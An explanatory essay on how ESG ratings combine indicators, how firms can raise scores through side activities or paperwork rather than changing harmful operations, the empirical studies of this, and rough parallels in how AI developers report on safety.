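# Offsetting and substitution in corporate ratings, and how to tell them apart in AI developers' safety reporting

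## What a composite rating measures, and four ways a firm can respond to one

A composite rating combines many indicators into a single score or grade. Schools, hospitals and countries receive them. For companies, the best-known kind is the ESG rating, which grades a firm on environmental, social and governance matters such as its emissions and waste, its treatment of workers and customers, and the make-up of its board. Fund managers use ESG ratings to pick shares and, according to the CFA Institute's *What are ESG scores and ratings?* (2024), lenders may offer lower interest rates for better ESG performance.

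A better rating can therefore be worth money, and a firm whose main business does harm has two broad ways to get one. It can change that business, or it can leave it alone and add good works. The letter grade is often the same in both cases. A similar problem may arise now that outside groups have begun to grade the developers of the most advanced AI systems on safety.

### From indicators to a letter grade

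MSCI, a company that sells stock indices and research to investors, is the largest ESG rater. Its *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) sets out 33 "key issues", such as carbon emissions or health and safety, under three pillars: environment, social and governance. MSCI rates every company on the six governance issues. For each industry, it adds between two and seven of the other 27, mainly those where the industry's ordinary business does substantial harm to other people.

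For each environmental or social issue, MSCI calculates two scores between 0 and 10. The exposure score reflects what the company does and where. For example, a utility that burns lignite has higher carbon exposure than one that runs hydroelectric dams. The management score reflects how the company handles that exposure, and averages indicators of strategy, programmes and targets, and performance. MSCI then combines the two, so a company with more exposure needs better management to reach the same combined score.

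A client presentation by MSCI (2026) shows how an illustrative American electronics company is scored on its management of privacy and data security. The score starts from the average of ten indicators, each with a weight of 7.5 or 11.7 per cent, including the scope of the data protection policy, employee training and the frequency of security audits. The average is 9.0, from which MSCI subtracts 1.3 for controversies, leaving 7.7. All ten indicators describe things the company has in place and none counts leaked records, so harm affects this score only through the deduction for controversies.

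MSCI then weights the issues. Each environmental or social issue usually makes up 5 to 30 per cent of the total. An issue on which the industry has a high impact and which could affect companies within two years counts three times as much as a low-impact, long-term one. Governance makes up at least 33 per cent in every industry. MSCI introduced that minimum in November 2020, according to its *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026); before 2014, the average industry weight on corporate governance, the larger part of today's governance pillar, was 6 per cent. So at least 33 per cent of a coal-burning utility's score, before any comparison with its peers, now depends on matters such as its board, executive pay, accounting and tax.

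MSCI scores the governance pillar by starting from a perfect 10 and deducting points for each fault. It chose this method so that strength in one area of governance cannot offset weakness in another. However, it then combines the governance score with the scores for environmental and social issues in a weighted average, where a high score can offset a low one. Fidelity International, an asset manager, points out that a company with poor environmental practices can still get into an ESG fund if above-average social and governance results raise its overall score enough.

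In the last step, MSCI rescales the weighted average against the company's industry and divides the result into seven bands, from CCC at the bottom to AAA at the top. An oil company with an AAA is therefore rated highly compared with other oil companies. Pictet's *ESG ratings under the microscope*, a study by another asset manager, found that the average oil and gas firm and the average media firm had about the same MSCI headline score in February 2023, because MSCI had centred each industry on its own average. Sustainalytics, a rival that scores all companies on one absolute scale, rated oil and gas well below media. In July 2023 Chevron held an A from MSCI, the third best of seven grades, and a "high risk" label from Sustainalytics, the second worst of five.

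Under MSCI's method, a company with very high exposure to a risk cannot score 10 on that issue, however well it manages the risk. But its competitors face much the same limit, so comparing companies within the industry probably removes much of the effect. MSCI also reset the minimum and maximum benchmarks for oil and gas refining in March 2022, August 2023 and November 2024, so a refiner's grade could have changed on any of those dates without any change at the refinery.

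MSCI can estimate a company's exposure from ordinary financial accounts, but to assess management it relies much more on the company's own ESG disclosures. If a company gives no injury figures, MSCI enters a 3 out of 10, so a firm whose true record would earn a 1 scores higher by not disclosing it. MSCI is stricter about governance policies and assumes that a company has no policy if it doesn't disclose one. Disclosure also takes staff, which may help explain why large companies score better than small ones, a pattern Pictet found at both MSCI and Sustainalytics.

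In March 2026 MSCI replaced its 2024 method with a version that puts more emphasis on quantitative performance data and adds a scoring framework for company targets. That should narrow the gap between what a firm has written down and what it does. The broad structure is the same. Indicators feed into key issues, which feed into an industry-adjusted score, which is converted to a letter.

Other raters use different methods, and their results disagree. Pictet cites correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between pairs of ESG ratings, compared with 0.96 or more between the credit ratings of Moody's and S&P. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019) traced 56 per cent of the disagreement to measurement, meaning that raters score the same attribute differently. They traced another 38 per cent to the choice of attributes and only 6 per cent to the weights. They also found that a rater's overall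 view of a firm influences how it scores particular categories. If so, well-publicised good works might improve a firm's scores in unrelated categories, although the study did not test this.

### Risk to the company, or effect on the world

An ESG rating can measure either how much environmental, social and governance trouble could cost the company or how much good or harm the company does to everyone else. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) uses "ESG rating" for both, so long as the rating follows an established method and a defined ranking system. EU law calls the pair "double materiality".

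The biggest raters answer the first question. MSCI (2026) currently defines its ratings as opinions on how companies manage "financially relevant" risks and opportunities, meaning those that may bring losses or benefits to the company itself. Clarity AI's *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026) takes the same approach on a scale of 1 to 100, again relative to industry peers. Some smaller agencies try to rate impact.

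A coal-fired utility can correctly receive a high score on a rating that investors use to judge whether environmental problems will reduce its profits. It might have good insurance and a careful board, and operate in a country with no carbon price, where the regulator lets it pass the cost of fuel and clean-up on to its customers. Someone who reads the same score as a measure of how much the utility pollutes the air will be mistaken, even though no one has cheated.

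Trellis' *The secret life of ESG ratings* recounts a Businessweek investigation of all 155 upgrades that MSCI gave to S&P 500 companies between January 2020 and June 2021. One went to McDonald's, whose greenhouse gas emissions had risen by about 7 per cent over four years. MSCI cited the company's environmental practices as a reason for the upgrade. MSCI had dropped carbon emissions from the calculation because it judged that climate change posed no risk to McDonald's profits and offered no opportunity.

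Linda-Eling Lee, then MSCI's global head of ESG and climate research, replied that the public was projecting onto the ratings a purpose they did not have. That is partly fair, but Trellis also found the slogan "Better investing for a better world" on MSCI's own ESG investing page. Lee also argued that companies that manage their financial risks well tend to benefit others, for instance by treating workers better. A rating of financial risk can indeed reflect harm to others when the harm threatens the company's finances. Pictet gives the example of a logging firm that damages protected areas and may lose its licence there. But such a rating does not reflect harm that costs the company nothing, which is often the harm outsiders care about most.

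Switching to impact ratings would not solve the problem, because they can also let good results offset bad ones. MSCI sells a separate assessment of how well companies' products and practices align with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It states that, for most of the grades in this assessment, misalignment on one characteristic may be offset by alignment on another.

The EU regulation deals mainly with disclosure. It applies from 2 July 2026, according to *ESG Rating Providers* by ESMA, the EU securities regulator, which supervises the raters. Under the preamble, raters should make clear which of the two questions a rating addresses. They should preferably give separate environmental, social and governance ratings rather than a single blended one, and should disclose the weights if they do blend them. The preamble leaves the choice of method to the raters. Readers in Europe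 should find it easier to learn what a grade means, but the grade can still mix added good works with reduced harm.

### Four responses by one power company

A firm's core operation is the activity that produces the harm or risk in question, such as burning coal. A side activity is something good that the firm does or funds without changing its core operation.

A hypothetical power company emits 100 units of soot a year, 80 from a large coal plant and 20 from its other plants. It wants a better rating and has four options. In the table, total emissions means the soot from all of these plants, whoever owns them, plus the soot from any other plant that increases its output to fill a gap in supply.

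| Response | What the company does | Its own emissions | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carries on as before | 100 | 100 |
| Offsetting | Funds a wind research centre | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguard on the core | Fits filters that catch half the coal plant's soot | 60 | 60 |
| Relocation | Sells the coal plant to a buyer who runs it as before | 20 | 100 |
| Substitution | Closes the coal plant and supplies wind power in its place | 20 | 20 |

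Offsetting means raising a score through side activities while the core operation continues unchanged. The research centre may be worth having, since its work might make wind power cheaper in ten years and that benefit could perhaps be measured, but it doesn't reduce this year's soot. MSCI's method could still give credit for such a centre, because it includes a key issue for opportunities in renewable energy and treats research programmes as a sign that a firm can seize opportunities later. It would no longer be offsetting if the company built wind farms and burned less coal as a result, because the distinction depends on how much coal the company burns, regardless of its spending on wind.

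A safeguard on the core makes each unit of the core operation less harmful without reducing its volume. The plant's soot equals the tonnes of coal it burns times the soot that escapes per tonne. The filters halve the soot per tonne, so the plant's soot falls from 80 units to 40. This reduction is real, but it lasts only as long as the plant doesn't burn more coal. If the company later burns twice as much, perhaps because cleaner chimneys made it easier to get a permit, soot returns to 80 units even though every filter still works.

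Relocation means moving a harm outside the boundary that the rating covers. After the sale the company reports 20 units, as it would after a closure, but the plant still emits the same amount of soot if the buyer runs it as before. The buyer might also run it harder or clean it up, and what new owners do after real sales is an empirical question. A rating of the company alone can easily fail to reflect the difference between a sale and a closure. For example, MSCI calculates a utility's exposure from the fuels it uses and each fuel's share of its sales, assets or operations, and both a sale and a closure remove the coal plant from that calculation.

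Substitution means reducing, stopping or replacing the harmful part of the core operation. The figure of 20 in the last row assumes that wind supplies the missing power. If a neighbouring company's gas plant supplies it instead and emits 10 units, the total is 30. If an equally dirty coal plant nearby supplies it, the total returns to 100, and the closure has had the same effect as the sale. Assessing even a true closure therefore requires checking what happened outside the company.

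Real firms mix these responses, often in the same year and the same press release. A company might fund the centre, install filters at one plant and sell another. Its emissions would fall because of the filters and the sale, not because of the centre.

The literature on composite indices uses a similar word, "substitutable", with almost the opposite meaning. Two indicators are substitutable if a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other, as when good governance makes up for soot pollution. This property, which makes offsetting worthwhile, is also called compensability, a name that avoids the confusion. In the power company's case, substitution concerns what happens to the coal plant, regardless of how anyone calculates a score.

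### AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. Such a model is a very large computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which an automatic process adjusts the program's internal settings using enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Training requires large numbers of specialised chips. The developer then releases the finished model to the public, sells access to it or uses it in-house.

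Capability work is the research, computing and engineering meant to make models more capable, including larger training runs, better training methods, and more and better data. Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards meant to reduce harm from models. It includes testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, developing methods for getting models to do what their developers intend, and monitoring for misuse after release. The two overlap. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to cause harm by accident, and also makes it a better product.

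Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules that links levels of model ability or risk to required safeguards. A typical rule is "if tests show that a model can do X, we will have Y in place before we release it". Such a framework is a promise about the developer's core operation. It may or may not change decisions about training or release, just as a utility's emissions policy may or may not change its emissions.

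The four responses have rough counterparts in AI development. A developer that pays for safety research at universities without changing its training plans comes close to offsetting. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons is a safeguard on the core. Relocation might mean passing a model to a partner whose releases the developer's framework does not cover. Substitution would mean cancelling or postponing a training run, or training a narrower and less dangerous model instead.

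The counterparts are rough, partly because there is no agreed unit for the risk from a frontier model, as there is for soot. The last two columns of the table therefore can't be filled in yet. People also dispute whether capability work counts as a harmful core operation at all, partly because more capable models bring benefits, including to safety work. Side activities are also harder to tell apart from safeguards than they were for the power company, because a method that a safety team develops on the side can end up in the next model, whereas a wind research centre will never remove soot from a coal plant's chimney.

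## Working out how much a side activity can raise a score

The power company's research centre and its chimney filters both cost money, and a manager who cares only about the grade will choose whichever raises it more. The choice depends on the formula that combines the indicators, the inputs the rater uses, and any adjustments the rater makes to the result. If the rater publishes its weights, an outsider can do much of the calculation by hand, for an ESG rating or for an AI safety scorecard that averages its grades.

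### Three ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a rater gives the company three scores from 0 to 100: 20 for core conduct (how cleanly it runs its plants), 40 for side activities and 60 for governance. The weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The company is considering two plans. One would raise side activities to 90 and change nothing at the plants. The other would raise core conduct to 57.5.

In the table, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the scores for core conduct, side activities and governance, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, which add up to 1.

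| Rule | Formula | Now | Side activities at 90 | Core conduct at 57.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ | 38 | 53 | 53 |
| Weighted geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ | 34.2 | 43.7 | 52.2 |
| Minimum | the lowest of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the first plan adds 50 points to an indicator with a weight of 0.3, and the second adds 37.5 points to an indicator with a weight of 0.4. Each plan therefore raises the overall score by 15 points, to 53.

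The same reasoning gives a general exchange rate. Each point lost on core conduct lowers the composite by w₁, and each point gained on side activities raises it by w₂. The company therefore needs w₁/w₂ points of side activities to make up for one point of core conduct, which here is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. That rate is the same whether core conduct stands at 90 or at 2. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that weights in such a formula are trade-offs, although the people who choose them usually mean them to express importance. If a rater gives core conduct the largest weight, a company needs more side-activity points to offset a fall in it, but can still do so.

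Under the geometric mean, the higher a company's side activities already score, the more points they must gain to make up for each point of core conduct. One extra point on an indicator raises the composite by a proportion equal to the indicator's weight divided by its current score, so an extra point adds more when the score is low. The exchange rate becomes (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁). It starts at 2.67 points of side activities for each point of core conduct and reaches 6 when side activities score 90. To match the second plan's 52.2, side activities would have to score about 164, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

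Under the minimum rule, the first plan doesn't change the composite, because core conduct is still the lowest score. The second plan raises the composite to 40, at which point side activities become the lowest score. The last 17.5 points of improvement at the plants therefore don't raise the composite.

The formulas also limit how much side activities can raise a score. A perfect 100 for side activities adds 18 points to the arithmetic mean, as much as raising core conduct from 20 to 65. Under the geometric mean, it has the same effect as raising core conduct from 20 to about 40, and under the minimum rule it has no effect.

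So only the arithmetic mean gives the two plans the same score. The geometric mean makes offsetting harder but still allows it. Raising core conduct to 36.7 would also produce a composite of 43.7, and someone who sees only the composite cannot tell whether the company improved its core conduct or its side activities. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make this point about all "power means", the family that includes both averages. Once the scores are suitably transformed (by taking logarithms, for the geometric mean), indicators compensate for each other just as they do in the arithmetic mean. Neither the geometric mean nor the minimum rule gives core conduct special status, because both favour whichever score is lowest. If a company had 60 for core conduct and 20 for side activities, only more side activities would raise its score under the minimum rule.

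Most ESG ratings behave much like the arithmetic mean. Berg and colleagues tried to reproduce six agencies' 2014 ratings of 924 firms with a weighted sum of category scores. The sums accounted for 79 to 99 per cent of the variation. MSCI had the lowest figure, apparently because its weights differ by industry, and its fit within single industries was well above 90 per cent.

Their estimated weights show how much one activity could offset another in real ratings. In the Moody's rating, philanthropy had a weight of 0.073 and greenhouse gas emissions had 0.033. A firm whose emissions score fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms' scores spread) could make up the loss by raising its philanthropy score by less than half a standard deviation. Comparing philanthropy with emissions alone is somewhat unfair to Moody's, which also scored energy, with a weight of 0.103. Offsetting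 a one standard deviation fall in the energy score instead would take a rise of about 1.4 standard deviations in philanthropy. Even so, philanthropy could make up for pollution at a roughly fixed rate.

### What raters do before and after averaging

MSCI had no philanthropy indicator in that sample. It scores only the issues it has selected for a company or its industry, which limits what the company can gain from unrelated good works. Its 2024 method also kept a company's score on an "opportunity" issue, such as renewable energy, close to 5 out of 10 if the company had little exposure to that issue. A software firm would therefore probably gain little from a wind research centre, while a power company could gain more.

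The same research centre raises a company's score much more in an industry whose companies have similar scores, because MSCI adjusts the score by comparing the company with its industry peers. MSCI (2026) still uses this comparison to define its letter grades. Under the 2024 method, MSCI took a low and a high benchmark for each industry, normally the 5th and 95th percentiles of companies' scores, and stretched the range between them to fill a scale from 0 to 10. Before this adjustment, either plan would raise the example company's average from 3.8 to 5.3 out of 10. If the industry's benchmarks are 3 and 6, its adjusted score rises from 2.7 to 7.7 and its grade rises four steps, from B to AA. If the benchmarks are 2 and 8, its adjusted score rises from 3.0 to 5.5 and its grade rises one step, from BB to BBB.

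Rescaling also removes whatever the companies in an industry have in common. If they all burn coal in much the same way and all get 20 for core conduct, their ranking depends on side activities and governance. Clarity AI's peer comparisons probably have a similar effect.

At either end of the scale, both plans may leave a company's score unchanged, because MSCI cuts adjusted scores off at 0 and 10. Its April 2026 figures for 9,052 issuers show spikes at both ends. A company far below its industry's low benchmark can clean up its plants considerably and still score 0. In March 2026 MSCI also introduced a buffer of 0.1 around the boundaries between grades. The buffer should matter only for very small gains, since with benchmarks of 3 and 6, one extra point out of 100 for side activities moves the adjusted score by 0.1.

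Rewarding policies causes a different problem, because a company can then raise its core conduct score with paperwork. Suppose half of that score comes from the company's environmental policies and half from its soot emissions, and both halves stand at 20. If the company writes excellent policies that score 95 but emits as much soot as before, its core conduct score rises to 57.5. The composite is then 53 under the arithmetic mean, 52.2 under the geometric mean and 40 under the minimum rule, the same as if the company had earned the increase by cleaning up its plants. No formula for combining indicators can correct this, because the error is in the core conduct indicator itself.

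Raters mix measures of policies with measures of outcomes. Berg and colleagues note in an earlier draft that an indicator may record a policy, such as the existence of a code of conduct, or an outcome, such as the frequency of incidents. In their estimates for Moody's, environmental policy had a weight of 0.187, more than five times that of greenhouse gas emissions.

The performance data that MSCI has emphasised since March 2026 only partly solve this. On ten issues, including carbon emissions and toxic waste, MSCI now scores such data by trend and by intensity, which is the amount of harm per unit of business, such as emissions per dollar of sales. Intensity can detect a safeguard on the core operation but not a change in that operation's volume. Filters would improve the power company's intensity, but doubling both its output and its soot would leave its intensity unchanged, and halving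 both would earn it no credit.

Penalties for controversies add some evidence of actual harm to a rating. Under its 2024 method, MSCI sorts cases into four levels, from minor to very severe, by how serious the harm is and how many people or places it affects. It deducts more for a case that points to structural problems in the company, and some cases do not affect the rating.

MSCI subtracts the penalty from the score for a single issue, so averaging across issues dilutes it. In one illustrative assessment, MSCI deducted 1.3 points out of 10 for controversies. If a deduction of that size applied in full to an issue with a weight of 10 per cent, it would lower the company's overall average by 0.13 points. The power company in the example could offset that by raising its score for side activities from 40 to a little over 44.

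A cap is harder to get around. If a rater capped the score of every company with an unresolved severe controversy at 40, the research centre could raise the composite only from 38 to 40. The same limit would apply to gains from the cleaner plants until the controversy ended, so a cap can also delay the reward for a real improvement. MSCI once used a milder rule with a similar purpose. In 2012 it significantly increased the weight on corporate governance for companies with a governance score below 2, which made a very bad governance score harder to outweigh.

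Penalties and caps also miss harm that never becomes a controversy. MSCI's definition of a controversy covers alleged breaches of law and of widely accepted international norms, so a coal plant that stays within its permit may never produce a case. The 2026 version takes account of a case's severity, whether it is still open and what part the company played. MSCI announced before the release that it would reduce the effect of cases that had concluded or that involved the company only indirectly. That may be reasonable for a forecast of financial risk, but it also means that a company's past harm may weigh less on its grade once the case closes.

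### Why new weights alone would not be enough

Giving core conduct more weight makes poor core conduct harder to offset with side activities, but if core conduct is badly measured, it also increases the reward for exploiting the bad measurement. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the example company starts at 32. More side activities raise its score to 42 and cleaner plants raise it to 54.5, so the two plans no longer have the same arithmetic mean. Offsetting the loss of one point of core conduct now takes three points of side activities instead of 1.33. But if policies make up half of the core conduct score, the company that only writes better policies also reaches 54.5, a gain of 22.5 points compared with 15 under the old weights.

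The study by Berg and colleagues suggests that bad or at least inconsistent measurement is common. They sorted the six agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that each agency's rating implied. For every pair of agencies, they split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope** is the disagreement that comes from categories which only one of the two agencies covers.
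- **Measurement** is the disagreement that remains on shared categories when both ratings use the same weights.
- **Weight** is whatever is left over.

The average shares, 56 per cent for measurement, 38 for scope and 6 for weight, depend partly on the method. Measurement rose to 60 per cent with another published list of categories. With a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still played a minor role. The shares also varied considerably between pairs of agencies. Scope was the largest source of disagreement for MSCI, because its exposure scores have no equivalent at the other agencies.

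When Berg and colleagues conclude that "adjusting weights will achieve little", they are writing about disagreement between raters, not about offsetting. If all six agencies let philanthropy make up for emissions at the same rate, their weights would add nothing to their disagreement, but all six would be equally open to offsetting. The 6 per cent figure therefore does not show that weights are unimportant to a company choosing between a research centre and filters. How firms react when a rater changes its weights is an empirical question.

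The finding on measurement does matter for offsetting, however, because the agencies often scored the same firms differently. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.38 on energy and 0.36 on water, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A rater that doubled the weight on energy would double the weight on a score that depends heavily on who produced it. The published weights may also understate how much a well-publicised side activity can raise a score, because a rater's overall view of a firm explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores.

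The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of weights. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on an index of technological achievement under several methods. South Korea, which had many patents but little royalty income and few internet connections, ranked between second and sixth under five ways of setting the weights. When the weights were equal and only the formula changed, it ranked fifth with the arithmetic mean and sixteenth with the geometric mean. Korea is an extreme case, whereas Finland stayed in the top three throughout. But a polluting company with many side activities has an uneven profile like Korea's, so its rank is also likely to change with the formula.

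### The case for compensation, and the faults of the alternatives

It is sometimes right to let indicators offset each other. If the power company cuts 40 units of soot at one plant and adds 10 at another nearby, people downwind breathe 30 units less, and a formula that did not combine the two changes would mislead them. Financial risks can offset each other too. An investor who loses a million dollars to a fine and saves a million by avoiding a strike is no worse off. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) accordingly adds up the risk that a company leaves unmanaged on each issue. Presumably the unmanaged risk on an issue cannot fall below zero, so good works beyond that point should not offset risk on other issues.

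An arithmetic mean also rewards every improvement, wherever a company makes it, so the company can start with the cheapest. This is an advantage if the improvements are of similar value to the people affected.

The argument is much weaker when the indicators measure different things that happen to different people. Better board procedures do nothing for someone with asthma who lives beside the coal plant. The OECD handbook accepts compensation among purely economic indicators but doubts that it suits indices that mix economic, social and environmental data. It also objects that an arithmetic mean treats each indicator's effect as independent of the others' levels, whereas in laboratory experiments several acidifying pollutants together damaged plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects.

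The alternatives have faults too. The minimum rule ignores every score except the lowest. In the example, governance could rise from 60 to 100 or fall to 20 without changing the composite. A single mistaken figure can also determine the whole grade if it is the lowest.

Another option in the handbook compares companies two at a time. For each pair, the rater adds up the weights of the indicators on which each company does better and splits the weight of any tie. If one company had carried out the first plan and an otherwise identical company had carried out the second, the one with cleaner plants would win by 0.55 to 0.45. But the size of each difference doesn't affect the result. A company that raised core conduct by one point, from 20 to 21, would also beat the company that had raised side activities by 50 points. The results can also be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead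 of A.

The geometric mean works poorly as a compromise when scores are near zero. If core conduct scores 0, the composite is 0 whatever the company does elsewhere, which is why the handbook requires strictly positive values. In the example, raising core conduct from 1 to 2 would add 3.3 points to the composite, compared with 0.7 points for raising it from 20 to 21. Small measurement errors at the bottom of the scale would therefore cause large differences between companies. MSCI gives some issues a score of 0, so it would have to shift its scale before using a geometric mean, and the size of the shift would affect the results.

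The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of the three component scores, so that a high score on one could less easily make up for a low score on another. Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that the new index put a much lower implicit value on longer lives in poor countries than in rich ones. He argued that if a poor country's health system collapsed and life expectancy fell, a little economic growth might still raise the country's index. He thought a different formula could have limited how much one score makes up for another while avoiding most of these trade-offs.

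The exchange rate explains much of his objection. If a country scores 0.1 on income and 0.5 on life expectancy, with equal weights, a gain of 0.01 on income makes up for a loss of 0.01 on life expectancy under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it makes up for a loss of about 0.045, because the income score is so low that even a small gain there raises the mean considerably.

The same thing could happen to a company rating. Imagine a clean power company that scores 80 for core conduct and only 5 for side activities. If it raises side activities from 5 to 10, its core conduct score can fall to about 76 under the arithmetic mean, or about 48 under the geometric mean, before the composite drops below its original level. A rater that adopted the geometric mean to discourage offsetting would therefore make offsetting easiest for clean companies that had so far done few good works.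 The rater could avoid this by leaving side activities out of the mean, and a separate minimum score for core conduct would at least limit how far the company could let its plants deteriorate.

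## What studies of rated firms found

The formulas show what a company could gain by offsetting, but how often companies do it is hard to measure, because firms don't announce that they funded, say, a research centre in order to keep a coal plant. Researchers have had to infer it from changes in firms' scores, spending and pollution around events such as a scandal, a downgrade or the sale of a plant.

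### Harm and good works in the same firms

If firms use good works to make up for harm, their good works should increase after the harm does. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested this with ratings of nearly 3,000 listed American companies from 1991 to 2005. The rater, KLD, assessed each company every year on about 80 yes-or-no items. Some were strengths, such as generous charitable giving, and others were concerns, such as substantial emissions. Most researchers subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get a single score. Kotchen and Moon totaled the two separately to see whether strengths increased after concerns did.

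The researchers compared each company with itself over time. When a company's concerns rose by one standard deviation, its strengths rose by about 0.10 standard deviations the next year, after allowing for size, debt and profitability. Comparing companies with one another gave a figure of 0.15. The link is statistically significant but small, so most of the variation in strengths must have had other causes.

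The results for governance look most like offsetting. When governance concerns increased, governance strengths did not change, but strengths in five other categories (community, diversity, employee relations, environment and product quality) increased by 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. Kotchen and Moon point out that the people responsible for governance also decide on good works, and seem to prefer adding them elsewhere to reforming themselves.

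Environmental strengths, by contrast, rose by 0.12 standard deviations after environmental concerns increased, the strongest link within any category. But KLD's environmental strengths included pollution prevention and clean energy, which can change a firm's core operation, and environmentally beneficial products, which may leave it unchanged. A polluter that gained a strength might have fitted filters or launched a green product line beside the old one. Kotchen and Moon also cite Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who found that KLD's environmental concerns summarised past performance well but that its strengths did not predict performance.

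The main rival explanation is attention. Raters may scrutinize a company more closely as it becomes more prominent, and so find more good and more bad. Controlling for size removes only part of this effect. Kotchen and Moon got very similar results without the one-year lag, which they take as a sign that their timing assumptions do not distort the results, but a common cause such as attention would produce the same pattern. They suggest that the link is stronger in industries under public scrutiny. Their results for cars and banks fit this suggestion, but it fits less well with mining and construction, or with refining, rubber and plastics, where they found no significant link.

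The study also did not track what happened to the concerns afterwards. A company that cleaned up its plants and gave to charity would look the same in these regressions as one that only gave to charity. The results therefore show that companies do good works after causing harm, but not that they do them instead of reforming.

Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal asked whether good works repair the financial damage that harmful conduct does. They used a statistical model in which good works, harmful conduct and financial performance could each affect the others over time. This let them compare four accounts: prosperous firms can afford good works, good works pay, good works make amends for past harm, and good works insure against future harm. Gilroy (2016) reported for the University of Notre Dame, in *Corporate social responsibility*, that good works improved financial performance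 but did not make up for a firm's past harm. Firms that took up good works to make amends did not get the returns that other firms did. Lenz, Wetzel and Hammerschmidt (2017), in *Can doing good lead to doing poorly?*, similarly found that good works added significantly less to a firm's value when the firm also behaved irresponsibly. Firms that try to make amends may be the ones in the deepest trouble, which would account for some of the weak returns.

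Investors and customers may discount good works by firms with bad records, but in a weighted average, a donation adds the same amount to the rating whichever firm makes it. A firm might therefore recover its grade without recovering its market value.

### Scores that rise within a month

A change in a rater's weights allows a cleaner test, because it changes how much a firm gains from scoring well on an indicator without changing the firm itself. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, used the monthly ratings that Sustainalytics published under its older method, a weighted sum of scores on individual criteria. Their data cover 300 companies from August 2009 to September 2019, with nearly 1.8 million monthly scores on 163 criteria, each from 0 to 100.

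When the weight on a criterion rose by one percentage point, a company's raw score on that criterion was about 0.9 points higher in the same month. The raw score does not include the weight, so a higher weight would not raise it automatically. The comparison controlled for each company's usual score on the criterion, and for anything that moved all of the company's scores, or all companies' scores on the criterion, that month. A rise of 0.9 points is about 14 per cent of a typical change in a score. This average probably reflects a few large jumps, since 0 and 100 were the most common scores. If one score in 110 went from 0 to 100 and the rest did not change, the average would rise by about 0.9 points.

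Scores did not fall when a criterion's weight fell. The effect was strongest for environmental criteria, weaker for social ones and not statistically significant for governance.

The speed matters because a month is too short to change most core operations. Replacing a coal plant takes years, and even fitting filters usually requires engineering work, permits and a shutdown. A company can draft a policy on human rights or money laundering in days. Sustainalytics also sent each company a draft of its report and asked for feedback and further information before publishing, which gave companies a chance to make such changes. Cornaggia and Cornaggia sorted the criteria into preparedness (mostly having policies), disclosure, and performance (such as carbon intensity or staff turnover). The effect was largest for preparedness.

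They then looked for changes in conduct, using the part of each score that the weights could predict. This part was not associated with fewer damaging news stories about the company over the following year. It also did not predict how much toxic waste companies released, recycled or treated over the next two years, with two tiny exceptions. Among criteria that measure performance, a rise of one standard deviation in the predicted score was associated with falls of 0.003 and 0.005 standard deviations in the chemicals that companies sent off-site for treatment or transfer two years later.

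The strongest alternative explanation is that Sustainalytics changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the weight. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that scores became more volatile when weights rose, as this explanation predicts. They reply that there is no obvious reason why a new scoring method would raise scores rather than lower them. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because an analyst who looks harder at a criterion that has become more important may find policies the company had all along, and raise its score even though the company did nothing. Cornaggia and Cornaggia could not test this directly because they could not see what companies sent to the rater. But under both explanations, the score rose without any detectable change in operations.

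MSCI, FTSE and S&P reward paperwork, as Sustainalytics does. In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) divided more than 150 indicators for 9,130 companies in 77 countries into aspirations (reports, policies, protocols and targets) and performance (outcomes and controversies). Companies whose aspirations were one standard deviation higher had ratings 0.19 to 0.55 standard deviations higher from the four raters. Companies that performed better did not get higher ratings from any of them. Companies with policies and targets on carbon dioxide scored 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Emissions themselves made no significant difference at three of the raters, and at S&P a 1 per cent cut in emissions added 0.0002 points.

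### Where the money goes after a rating changes

Replacing a harmful core operation is expensive, so substitution should show up in a company's capital spending, the money it puts into plant, equipment and buildings. Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025), in *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, looked for such evidence among listed firms. After a firm's ESG score rose, it issued more shares and took on less net debt, by similar amounts. The environmental part of the score accounted for the whole effect. The firm's capital spending and non-cash assets did not change.

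A firm that plans to sell shares might try to raise its rating first, in which case the planned sale would have caused the higher rating. Kräussl and colleagues therefore isolated the part of each rating change that was common to the firm's whole industry, which a single firm can hardly control. Share and debt issues responded strongly to that part too.

Kräussl and colleagues also found that using restated scores, a routine choice, could have given the opposite answer. Many ratings products contain these scores, which replace the ones investors saw at the time. A researcher who used them might wrongly conclude that higher ratings lead firms to accumulate assets. Kräussl and colleagues avoided this by assembling the ratings as they stood on each date.

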